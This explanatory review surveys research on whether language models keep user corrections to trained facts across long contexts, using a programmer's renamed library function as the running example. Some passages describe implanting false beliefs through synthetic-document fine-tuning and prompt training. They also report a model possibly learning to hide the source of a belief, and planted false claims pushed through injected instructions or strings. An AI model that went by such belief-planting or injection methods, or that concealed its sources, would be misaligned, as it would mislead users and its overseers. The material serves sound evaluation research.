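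Jeripity Venkata concludes that the early studies disagreed because their evidence differed in coherence, and that other apparent contradictions arise from comparing different situations. The claim about coherence rests on the older papers, since the new experiments didn't vary coherence. The figures of 100% also call for caution because they come from single sentences with a simple answer. GPT-5.2's losses on the passages of Sun and colleagues suggest that an instruction to trust the document works less well when the document is absurd.

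The first two columns are the most useful comparison for the programmer, because if the model has already written `load_frame` in the session, her correction has to overcome that answer as well as the model's training. DeepSeek's fall is partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer. Well-known facts were also harder to displace after the model had answered. Claude followed the false claim in 95.3% of cases about subjects with few Wikipedia readers, but only 71.7% about popular ones. A function that appears in thousands of public scripts is probably more like the popular subjects.

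The wording of the question can matter even more than any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course". In Qwen3-14B, the share of trained answers differed by 95 percentage points between the two wordings. They also found that smaller models sometimes followed the context because they had no trained answer. Several couldn't name the author of a single book in the test. Such a model can take up a new fact easily, but the test doesn't show whether it would accept a correction.

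### Stating a year without using it

A model can also accept a correction only partly. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current.

The declarative task asks for the year. The authors used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year, and averaged the answers. The associative task never asks. It gives the model the words "In 1960 there", for example, and compares the probabilities of the verbs that could come next. "Was" and "were" suggest that 1960 is in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" suggest that it isn't. The implied current year is the first year *y* for which

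P(past tense | "In y there") < P(present or future tense | "In y there")

Across 13 models that had been through only the first stage of training, the implied year was on average within ten months of the date their training data ended. The task therefore seems to measure something stable about the time from which a model writes, even though the words could come from a text written at any time.

The authors then put a sentence giving the current year into the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. Their main model was a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, which they had fine-tuned with a similar sentence in its prompts. It gave the target year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target in only 1.7%. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The mismatches were often large. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the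 fine-tuned model's answer was 1988, but its verbs implied 2022. Across all 351 targets, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

Larger models generally did better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time, but the 9B model implied it in 1.1% of cases and the 27B model in 53.3%, the best result of any model in the study. All the models were open and had at most 27 billion weights, so the gap between stating the right year and implying it may be smaller in the strongest commercial models.

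Fine-tuning on altered data didn't close the gap between the stated year and the year implied by the model's choice of verbs either. The researchers moved every number between 1000 and 9999 in ordinary training examples up or down by a fixed amount, so that a shift of 200 turned 2023 into 2223. They trained eight models this way, each with a different target year. The stated year was within a year of the target in all eight. The implied year matched the target in one and was within three years of it in two others. The model with a target of 2223 still chose verbs as if the year were 2022.

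A third method, which edits selected weights directly, could change either year but not both. An edit aimed at the verbs brought the implied year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year moved the stated year but not the implied one.

These results make sense if the two years have different origins. OLMo 2 learned the link between years and verb tenses from the huge body of text in the first stage of training, but it learned to state a consistent year only in later fine-tuning. When the authors traced both tasks inside the model, they found that the choice of tense depended on a single direction in the vector at the year's last token, much as in factual recall, but they found no consistent pathway for the stated year. A correction may therefore change what the model says about the date without affecting how it chooses verb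 tenses.

Something similar happens when a fact has unstated consequences. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two other large models by prompting them to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They complied on about 82.5% of direct questions about later events, but on only 19.2% of questions about something a later event had caused. For instance, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 70% of these indirect cases, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which didn't reason at length first.

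This is only indirect evidence about corrections, because ignoring a fact isn't the same as replacing one. Still, it suggests that the programmer should ask the model about a consequence of the new name as well as the name itself. If she can turn on extended reasoning, she should test the model in whichever mode she plans to use.

### How deep acceptance goes

A correction can also reach many of a model's answers and still give way under pressure. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues proposed measuring how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary training, which they call belief depth. It has three parts:

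- Generalisation: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning where it matters only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the vectors for the fact resemble those for facts the model learned in training.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model applied this fact in other tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot its ovens run.

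The researchers implanted some false facts through a system prompt. Claude wrote 20 versions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The main alternative was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, and the researchers trained the target model on them along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model brought up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

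Prompting and fine-tuning both generalised well, except for the most absurd facts, but their results differed when the false fact was challenged. Models were told to distrust what they had learned and reason from first principles, asked to find errors in text that assumed the false fact, and made to debate it for four turns with another model that argued against it. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

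Cakes do bake at 350°F, so a prompted model that changed its mind about them was right, and a corrected model should be open to genuine counter-evidence. Not every reversal here is therefore a defect. But the comparison shows that models give up a fact in the prompt much more easily than one trained into the weights. That would be a problem for the programmer if a mistaken colleague joined the session and insisted on the old name.

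The evidence from inside the model was mixed. A standard truth probe classed most of the prompted facts as true and the original facts as false, so the model can abandon a correction in an argument even if the correction passes this test. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified the prompted facts and most of the fine-tuned ones as implanted, missing only the most plausible fine-tuned facts, including all those about events after the model's training.

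### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts, which makes it impractical for a correction in the middle of a session. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to get a similar effect from a single run. They generated about ten thousand false facts, with several hundred documents for most of them, and trained a model to produce each document after seeing its fact in a marked field of the system prompt. They wanted the model to learn to treat whatever is in that field as true. They could then put in a fact the model had never seen and use it as a normal chat model. They did this to make safety evaluations more realistic, and don't recommend the method for models in public use.

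The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000, with each tenfold increase adding about 0.1. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rates were lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

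The score of 0.09 understates how useful the original model is to the programmer, because the measure counts "according to the information provided, it's `open_frame`" as a failure, and she would be happy with that reply. In a separate test on 80 facts, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

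The trained model was weaker when the user disputed the fact. In this test, the user first asks about the fact, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. The model passes only if it asserts the fact at the start and after both objections. The trained model did better than the original model with the same prompt, but not as well as models fine-tuned on documents about that one fact.

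Sutradhar and Roger also added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for responses that acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. This raised the belief rate further on several tests. But the reward measured almost the same thing as the belief rate, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

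To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates vectors from the middle of the network into the words they would favour at the output. They counted how often these included words such as "false" and "wrong". Such words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more common for a false fact than for a true one, both before and after reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just acting as if it believed the false fact, though the count could miss doubts that take another form.

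### Four checks for acceptance

The programmer can test for most of these failures with a few prompts. Before starting, she should ask for an import routine in a new session without the correction. If the model doesn't write `load_frame`, it has no learned habit to correct, and a later success would be little evidence that it accepted the correction.

She then makes the correction and runs four checks, each in its own copy of the conversation. If the checks shared one conversation, the model could copy `open_frame` from its answer to the direct question when it writes the script, which would make the task look easier than it is.

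| Check | Example | Result that counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Which function loads a table in the version we're using?" | It gives `open_frame`, however she words the question |
| Indirect question | "Will scripts written for the old version run after we upgrade?" | It expects imports to fail until someone changes the function's name |
| Dependent task | "Write a routine that imports the sales file." | The code calls `open_frame` |
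| Challenge | After a correct answer: "Are you sure about that name?" | It keeps `open_frame` |

The indirect question and the task shouldn't mention `load_frame` or `open_frame`, since a mention could act as a reminder. The task matters most to her because it is closest to what she'll want at turn eighty. For the direct question, the model may cite her message as its source. She should separately record answers that use neither name, because inventing a function name isn't a return to what the model learned in training.

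The challenge should express doubt without offering evidence. If she says that the official documentation still lists `load_frame`, the model might reasonably change its answer, and she would learn little from the change. She can also challenge the model on something she hasn't corrected, such as the name of another common function. If the model changes that answer too, it is giving in to doubt in general, and its dropping `open_frame` is only weak evidence that it hadn't accepted the correction.

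If the model's replies vary from run to run, she should repeat each check and record how often it passes, so that she can compare later rates with it. A perfect score on a few runs doesn't rule out failures. A model that gets the name wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty independent runs in a row, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. With a hundred runs, a model would have the same chance of a perfect score if it got the name wrong about 3% of the time.

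## Measuring whether the correction survives a longer context

Once the programmer knows that the model uses the new function name after being corrected, she can copy the conversation, add a different amount of filler to each copy, and ask for the import routine again. Suppose the model writes `open_frame` in 97% of runs without filler and in 70% after a hundred thousand tokens of filler. She can't attribute the whole 27-point drop to the model's training, because models also generally get worse at using information as the context grows. Few published experiments separate the two effects.

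### A contradictory passage in a growing text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, ran the closest experiment to hers. They started from WhoQA, a set of questions about names in which each name comes with several passages that give different answers. They asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only the names for which its answer never varied. For example, Mistral-7B answered that Wang Nan was a table tennis player each time they asked about Wang Nan's occupation, in five different wordings. They collected 300 examples for each model and called the set I-WhoQA.

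Each example has two passages. One matches the trained answer, here by describing Wang Nan as a table tennis player, and the other conflicts with it by describing Wang Nan as a speed skater. The researchers put one passage into the context along with irrelevant text and asked the question. They varied the context length by changing only the amount of irrelevant text. They tested two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

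Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with their training than when it matched. This gap grew with the length of the context and reached 10 points on Llama. With conflicting passages, the share of answers from training also rose as the context grew, most clearly on Llama, which can take longer inputs. This is fairly direct evidence that irrelevant text alone can make a model more likely to return to its trained answer.

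A widening accuracy gap between passages that match the model's training and passages that conflict with it doesn't show that the trained answer gets stronger. The gap would widen even if length only made the passage harder to use, because a model that fails to use the passage can still answer from memory, which is correct only when the passage matches its training. The programmer gets the wrong function name under either explanation, but finding the cause requires telling them apart.

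The experiment also differs from a correction in a conversation, because nobody tells the model that its trained answer is wrong, and the model never confirms the new one. In the Wang Nan example, the two passages describe different people, a table tennis player born in Liaoning in 1978 and a speed skater born in Jilin in 1987. A model that answers "table tennis player" after reading about the skater has ignored the passage, but its answer is true of the other Wang Nan. In the programmer's case, an answer that uses `load_frame` is wrong, because the programmer has said that it no longer exists. Both models are also small and old by current standards, with seven and eight billion weights.

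The scoring is another limit, because Fu and colleagues included only answers that clearly matched one of the two sources. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in a short context and gives the passage's answer to 90, the trained answer to 5 and something else to 5. In a long context, the numbers are 60, 5 and 35. If the other answers are excluded, the share of trained answers rises from 5/95 (5.3%) to 5/65 (7.7%), although the model gives the trained answer no more often. *When Context Misleads* (2026), a study of when models should apply a rule from their prompt, uses a similar ratio but also has a category for answers that match neither source. Reporting the number of these answers at each context length would show whether they account for a rise in the ratio.

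### Making distant text easier to use

Fu and colleagues then tried STRING, a method other researchers had designed to improve how models use long contexts. Attention needs a way to represent how far apart two tokens are, and Llama and Mistral use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Very large distances are rare in training, so STRING replaces them with smaller ones that are common in training. It doesn't require further training.

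The researchers tested STRING on questions from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset. It raised accuracy when the context contained the right answer and the model's trained answer was different. It lowered accuracy when the trained answer was right and the context looked relevant but didn't support it. The researchers also asked I-WhoQA questions in contexts containing only irrelevant text. As this text got longer, models with ordinary RoPE increasingly ignored it and answered from memory. With STRING, they more often picked a wrong answer out of the text.

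The first group is quite like the programmer's situation, since the model's memory is wrong and the context is right. The result suggests that changing how a model represents distance can recover some of what it loses in a long context. But the programmer also relies on the model's memory for the functions whose names haven't changed. A model that relies more on its context everywhere may keep using `open_frame` but also start copying irrelevant names from old debugging output.

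### Asking the same question again

Models can abandon an answer even when the context has hardly grown. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages containing false claims, such as that the BBC develops macOS. The models at first rejected these claims. Adding either a plain instruction or an unreadable string to the passage got them to give the planted answer. The researchers then asked the identical question twice more in the same conversation, with no new evidence. The table gives the percentage of planted answers that the models repeated, counting only cases where both kinds of added text had worked the first time.

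| Model | Instruction, second asking | Instruction, third asking | String, second asking | String, third asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 97.1 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 73.3 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 67.6 | 32.4 | 30.6 |

When Llama dropped a planted answer, it sometimes openly retracted it. In one case it answered "Islam" and added that its initial statement had been incorrect. Repeating a question may imply that the first answer was unsatisfactory, as it might in a conversation between people. The planted facts were all false, so a model that dropped one was usually returning to the truth. Dinh Ho and colleagues didn't test true corrections of outdated beliefs, which models may retain better. For two of the models, the scores with an instruction also went back up when the question was asked a third time, so a model that reverts at one point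 may still give the corrected answer later.

Trained answers seem to be less sensitive to repetition. *Not One Belief* (2026) took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row. Repeating the questions fixed only three of the answers by the tenth turn, while a message containing the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on its wording. The comparison is loose, because the model is different and these errors had already survived one repetition. Still, it suggests that repeating a question doesn't simply make a model change its answer at random. So the programmer shouldn't ask her test question at both turn twenty and turn eighty of the same conversation, because the first test could affect the second.

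### Nearly perfect scores at long range

Other experiments have found that a model can follow something it read more than a hundred thousand tokens earlier, even against a habit from training. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) uses familiar expressions that can be read literally or figuratively. A prompt might begin by describing a warehouse that stores sacks of beans. Up to 128K tokens of neutral filler follow (1K is 1,024 tokens), and then the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." The model has to decide whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped actual beans. In a matching prompt, the opening describes a team guarding confidential plans, so the figurative reading is right.

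The researchers ran each case in three ways. They asked for the meaning of the expression with the opening scene present, asked for it without the scene, and asked the model only to identify the scene. The second version shows what the model chooses by default. From these they calculated an override rate:

override rate = (cases wrong without the scene but right with it) / (cases wrong without the scene)

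The table gives results in per cent for the 50 English cases. All columns except the last combine seven context lengths.

| Model | Identified the scene | Override rate | Correct meaning | Correct meaning at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 90 |
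| MiniMax-M3 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 99.7 | 87.0 | 93.1 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.1 | 80.6 | 89.1 | 88 |

Three models made no mistakes, so reversion at these lengths isn't inevitable. The other five could nearly always identify the scene but sometimes kept their default reading. For example, the models made 19 errors on "cold feet", and in all 19 cases the same model had correctly identified the literal scene when asked about it. When the researchers put both questions into one prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro still identified every scene while misreading four or five of the 50 expressions. In a separate run with a million tokens of context, DeepSeek V4 Flash identified every scene and got 88% of the meanings right.

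One error at 128K changes the score by two points, so the small differences between the last two columns may be noise. The task is also easier than keeping a correction. Both meanings of the expression are legitimate, and the scene only shows which one applies. The prompt tells the model to use the whole document and gives it two answers to choose from. The programmer's model has to produce the new name itself, often with no reminder that an earlier message matters.

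Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found even better recall in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it up to 7,000 made-up facts about drugs, such as that compound DRG-0042 acts on target TGT-017 with a binding affinity of 47.3 nanomolar. The model had to return the exact number for a given compound and target. It scored 99% or 100% at every size, even when 7,000 facts filled nearly all of its context window (about 195,000 tokens). It also scored 100% on a set of 1,000 facts written to be easily confused. They asked 30 questions at each of the larger sizes and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

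### Why a fact without a rival is easier to keep

This is impressive recall, but DRG-0042 is an invented code, so the model has no trained answer to return to. For a corrected fact, the model has a strong alternative that doesn't depend on the context at all. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the corrected answer has support *s* from the context, its main rival has support *r*, and the model chooses between them with probability

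P(corrected answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − s))

Suppose a long stretch of filler reduces *s* from 8 to 5. For the compound, no particular wrong number has much support, so *r* is 0. The probability of the right answer falls from 99.97% to 99.3%, which a test with 30 questions would probably miss. For the function name, *r* is 4 because the model has seen `load_frame` so often in training, and the probability falls from 98.2% to 73.1%. These numbers are invented and a real model has more than two options, but the same weakening of the context can have almost no visible effect in one test and a serious effect in the other.

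Experiments are consistent with this. The Llama model that lost up to 10 points on conflicting passages scored at least 98.8% when Fu and colleagues asked it only to find an invented statement in a long text. Dinh Ho and colleagues gave their models passages on subjects about which the models had no competing belief, and without any added text the models accepted nearly all of them. One exception was a passage about Windows 13. Mistral rejected the question's premise, apparently because it did have a competing belief that no such version exists.

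### What is known about current frontier models

No published study appears to have tested current frontier models for reversion by correcting a trained fact, confirming that the model accepts the correction, adding unrelated text, and counting how often the model returns to the trained answer. Neither perfect recall of invented facts nor the weaker performance of a Llama model from 2024 can substitute for such a test.

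*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In one condition, a user changes a requirement, then up to four rounds of neutral clarification follow. In the longer dialogues, the loss of accuracy could persist or deepen. But the user had stated the old requirement earlier in the conversation, so a model that goes back to it is reusing an outdated value from the context, not necessarily something it learned in training.

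They also found that adding two clarifications that didn't change the task lowered average accuracy across eight models from 55.4% to 51.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on coding tasks, although it did slightly better on mathematics and databases. The clarifications concerned the task, so they weren't strictly filler, but the result shows that we can't assume a recent model will ignore text that leaves the task unchanged.

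Newer models may accept corrections more readily. In an informal test reported in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, shubhamg found that when the user was right, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly "corrected" them 63% of the time, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5. The errors occurred mainly when the model remembered a competing claim more strongly than the true fact. The test did not measure whether Opus 5 would still hold to a correction later in a long session.

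### A test with an invented control

The programmer can separate the effect of training from the effect of length by running the same test on two sets of items. One set contains corrections to facts for which the model has a consistent answer from training. The other contains similar statements about invented entities, for which it has no trained answer. The drop in accuracy on the invented entities is an estimate of the effect of length alone. Any further drop on the corrected facts comes from the training prior.

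The second set is necessary because accuracy can fall as the context gets longer, even when the model learned no competing answer in training. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on tasks such as finding a sentence about the best writing tip someone got from a college classmate. Performance declined as the amount of irrelevant text grew, even though the sentence and the question stayed the same.

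In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) show one way to build the two sets. They replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones of the same type, then checked that the new names didn't already exist. Nine models did worse on questions about the invented versions, by up to 15.7%, although the excerpts were short. Invented items can therefore be harder even in a short context, so the programmer should compare how far the scores on each set fall as the context grows, not just the final scores.

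For her library, a pair of statements might be:

- "In the tables library, the function that loads a table is now called `open_frame`."
- "In the velquist library, the function that loads a table is now called `open_frame`."

Only the name of the library differs. She should first ask the model for an import routine from each library without these statements. The model should write `load_frame` for the real library every time. For velquist it may guess, but if it always makes the same guess, it has a prior for that item and she should replace it. She'll need many such pairs, covering different functions.

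She then puts each statement at the start of a conversation, adds, say, 0, 8,000, 32,000 or 100,000 tokens of filler, and ends with the same request in the same words. The filler should be the same for both sets and contradict neither statement, so that the model should still keep both. Chroma found that performance fell faster with length when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it, so a less similar question in the longest context could exaggerate the loss.

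Filler between the correction and the request increases both the total length and the distance back to the correction, as He and colleagues note of their own design. To separate the two effects, the programmer can add a condition that puts the same filler before the correction, which keeps the total length the same but leaves the correction close to the request.

In another copy of each conversation, she can ask the model what she said about the loading function. If it reports the correction accurately but writes `load_frame` in code, it can still retrieve the correction but has failed to apply it. She should also set the token limit high enough for a full reply. In one of Fu and colleagues' retrieval tests, Qwen2.5-14B scored 54.5% with a limit of 32 tokens and 93.0% with 64, because it often began by saying that it couldn't find the information and then gave it.

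The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. They are percentages of answers.

| | Corrected or stated answer | Trained answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted facts, no filler | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Contradicted facts, 100,000 tokens | 72 | 21 | 7 |
| Invented entities, no filler | 98 | – | 2 |
| Invented entities, 100,000 tokens | 90 | – | 10 |

Accuracy falls by 8 points on the invented entities and by 23 on the contradicted facts. The part that comes from the prior is

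(95 − 72) − (98 − 90) = 23 − 8 = 15 points

So 15 of the 23 points lost on contradicted facts come from the prior. The model would have kept these points without a trained answer to return to. The loss also depends on length, since the model followed 95% of the corrections when there was no filler. The calculation assumes that the filler would otherwise have lowered the scores on both sets equally, so the statements need to be closely matched.

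Trained answers rise by 18 points in this example, from 3% to 21%, while the subtraction gives only 15. The other 3 points are cases where the model would have lost the statement anyway. With an invented entity it would have made some other error, but here it gave the trained answer. A score that recorded only right and wrong answers would not show this, or the opposite case, in which accuracy fell by 23 points but most of the new errors were function names that had never existed.

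She should track individual items as well as totals. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), aggregate accuracy can hide predictions that flip when irrelevant text enters the context. A fall of 23 points could mean the model lost 23 corrections in every hundred, or lost 30 and gained 7 others. An item counts as reversion only if its answer changes from the corrected one to the trained one. Some of these changes may be due to chance if the software samples tokens at random, so she should run the test without filler twice and count the items that change between runs.

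The margin of error on the 15 points depends on the number of items in each set. If the four accuracy figures are treated as independent, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way with 200 items and about 17 with 50. With 50 items, the data would therefore be compatible with the prior having no effect.

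## Telling a return to training from other failures

If the model writes the wrong function name at turn eighty, the name may come from something earlier in the conversation rather than from training. The programmer should first check which wrong name the model wrote, and then what came before it in the conversation.

| What she sees | Likely source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `load_frame`, although nothing since the correction supports it | The training prior | See whether the model also writes it in an empty session |
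| `read_frame`, which she gave by mistake and then replaced | A stale value | Leave her mistake out of a copy of the conversation |
| `load_frame`, after a colleague argued for it | A view the conversation argued for | Put neutral filler in place of the argument |
| Doubt about `open_frame`, after she withdrew one of two reasons for it | A justified conclusion, needlessly dropped | Confirm that the other reason is enough by itself |

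`load_frame` appears twice, so the name alone doesn't always settle the matter.

### Old values in the context

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of stale values. Its simplest test gives a variable one value after another, adds unrelated lines to control the length, and asks for the current value. With two old values in the text, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time at 20 lines and 70% at 80 lines. With eight old values, it was right 51% of the time at 20 lines and 38% at 80. With no old values, it was nearly perfect at both lengths.

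The model made 333 errors. In 331 of them it returned an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it copied a different value from the text. Extra length did little harm until there was a rival answer, as in the comparison between a corrected fact and an invented compound, but here the rival came from the context rather than from training.

Larger models could handle more updates. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 prompts wrong, each time giving an old value. It got every prompt of that length right when there were no old values. In a separate test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length, got all 36 right.

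Frontier models did fail when the updates depended on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 entries, some for a warehouse with 16 slots that each held a parcel, and similar ones for software releases. An entry could move the contents of two, three or four slots around a cycle, but some entries had no effect because the move was aborted or made only in a test copy. The model had to name the item in a particular slot at the end of the log. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and hit its output limit on nine others. Both models got all 40 right when given a list of each slot's final contents.

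In all 13 of the wrong answers it completed, Opus named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence that the model prefers old values, because with 16 items and hundreds of moves, nearly every item has been in nearly every slot. An error anywhere in the calculation will therefore usually lead to an item that was once there. In one case, Opus traced an item correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next. The logs show that a frontier model can lose track of a state that its context fully determines, but they reveal little about cases where one message states the new name outright.

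The form of the question affects the diagnosis too. On an existing benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answer and only 29.4% when it chose from a list. The programmer should therefore have the model write the function name itself.

### Available but not chosen

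A model that returns an old value may have lost the current one, or may still have it but fail to select it. Guo and colleagues investigated this with a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). Its core is 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference in 589 of them and the current one in 471.

These numbers make the model look worse than it is. In half of the dialogues, the user says near the end that they are still thinking about the old option, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Rewording the remark to say that the old choice no longer applied raised Qwen's accuracy on those dialogues from 12.3% to 62.5%, and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 98.5%.

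Even a clearly outdated mention of the old answer could make a model more likely to give that answer if it came shortly before the question. In a matched test, the researchers changed only the position of such a mention. Qwen gave the old answer 14.8% of the time when the mention came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came 2 to 8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave the old answer in either position.

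Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original dialogues to see whether the current value was still available. The probe used the final-layer vector where the answer begins to choose among 21 possible values. In dialogues where the model answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it between 3.2% and 6.4%. Information about the current value had therefore reached the last layer, although a probe can't show that the model used it.

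The researchers then measured where attention went. For each head they added up the attention on old values, A_old, and on the current value, A_current, and calculated

old-value share = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, after adjustment for prompt length. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, which is consistent with no difference. The probe results held in both models, but the link between attention and errors was clear only in Qwen.

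A difference in attention could also be a side effect of something else, so the researchers swapped parts of the computation. They took 120 prompts that Qwen had got wrong in the simpler test and made a second version of each, which Qwen got right. In the second version, they renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so the old values stayed in place but no longer belonged to the variable Qwen was asked about.

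The researchers then copied vectors from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the current value's lead over the old one this restored. Vectors from the late layers restored 78.1% of the lead on average, while those from the early and middle layers restored none. Each token also has a key, a vector that helps determine how much attention the token receives. Copying only the keys of the old assignments restored 49.2% of the lead.

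Guo and colleagues' test of timing on Pythia-160M, a small model, comes closest to the programmer's problem. In conversations the model got wrong, they replaced the key of the statement that updated the value with the key from a conversation the model got right. This corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between.

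In 82 of the 121 failures in this test, the model favoured the current value just after the update and switched to the old one later. This resembles a correction that the model follows at first and later stops following, except that the old answer was in the context. Larger models made too few errors to analyse in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B gave an old value in only 2 of 72 trials.

Redirecting attention at the moment of answering worked much better than repairing the update. In selected heads, the researchers added a number β to the attention scores of tokens that held the current value and subtracted it from the scores of tokens that held old ones:

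- current value: s′ = s + β
- old values: s′ = s − β

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old one by e^(2β). In five models, the researchers chose β separately for each dialogue to reach a target ratio. The table gives accuracy in per cent on dialogues set aside for testing. The last column shows accuracy when they instead restated the current value just before the question.

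| Model | No change | Redirected attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Across these models, redirection corrected 2,558 of 2,848 old-value errors and preserved at least 98% of already correct answers. A cruder version that used the same β for every dialogue corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

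The method depends on a program that finds the current value first, so it is mainly evidence that these models often fail at selection. It may also help less with reversion, because part of its effect comes from reducing attention to old values in the context. If the old answer comes only from the weights, the context contains no old values to reduce attention to, and the method can only strengthen the correction.

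### Replaced values still compete

Errors of this kind become very common when a context contains many updates. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the last value of each. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. It also fell when the input length was held constant. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped.

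In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value or the latest. Every model was worse at recalling the latest. Of the errors on the latest value, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category, and in most of the rest the model gave no value. Only 0.2% were values that had never appeared in the stream. So if the programmer's model writes a function name that is neither in the conversation nor its usual answer from training, a stale value is an unlikely explanation.

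The studies disagree about which old value tends to come back. Guo and colleagues found that it was most often the one replaced most recently. With eight old values, it accounted for 43.9% of old-value errors, compared with 12.5% if the errors were spread evenly. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors tended towards the earliest values when there were few updates. So if the programmer has changed a name several times in a session, she can't assume that the model will return to the last one she replaced.

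A value can interfere with a model's later answers even if it was never in force. Chen and colleagues compared matched dialogues in which a user either proposed a change and then rejected it, or made only neutral clarifications. In one example, the user considers buying two bags instead of four and decides against it. Across eight models, average accuracy was 47.4% with the rejected proposal and 51.0% with the neutral clarifications. The new errors after a rejected proposal often contained the rejected content.

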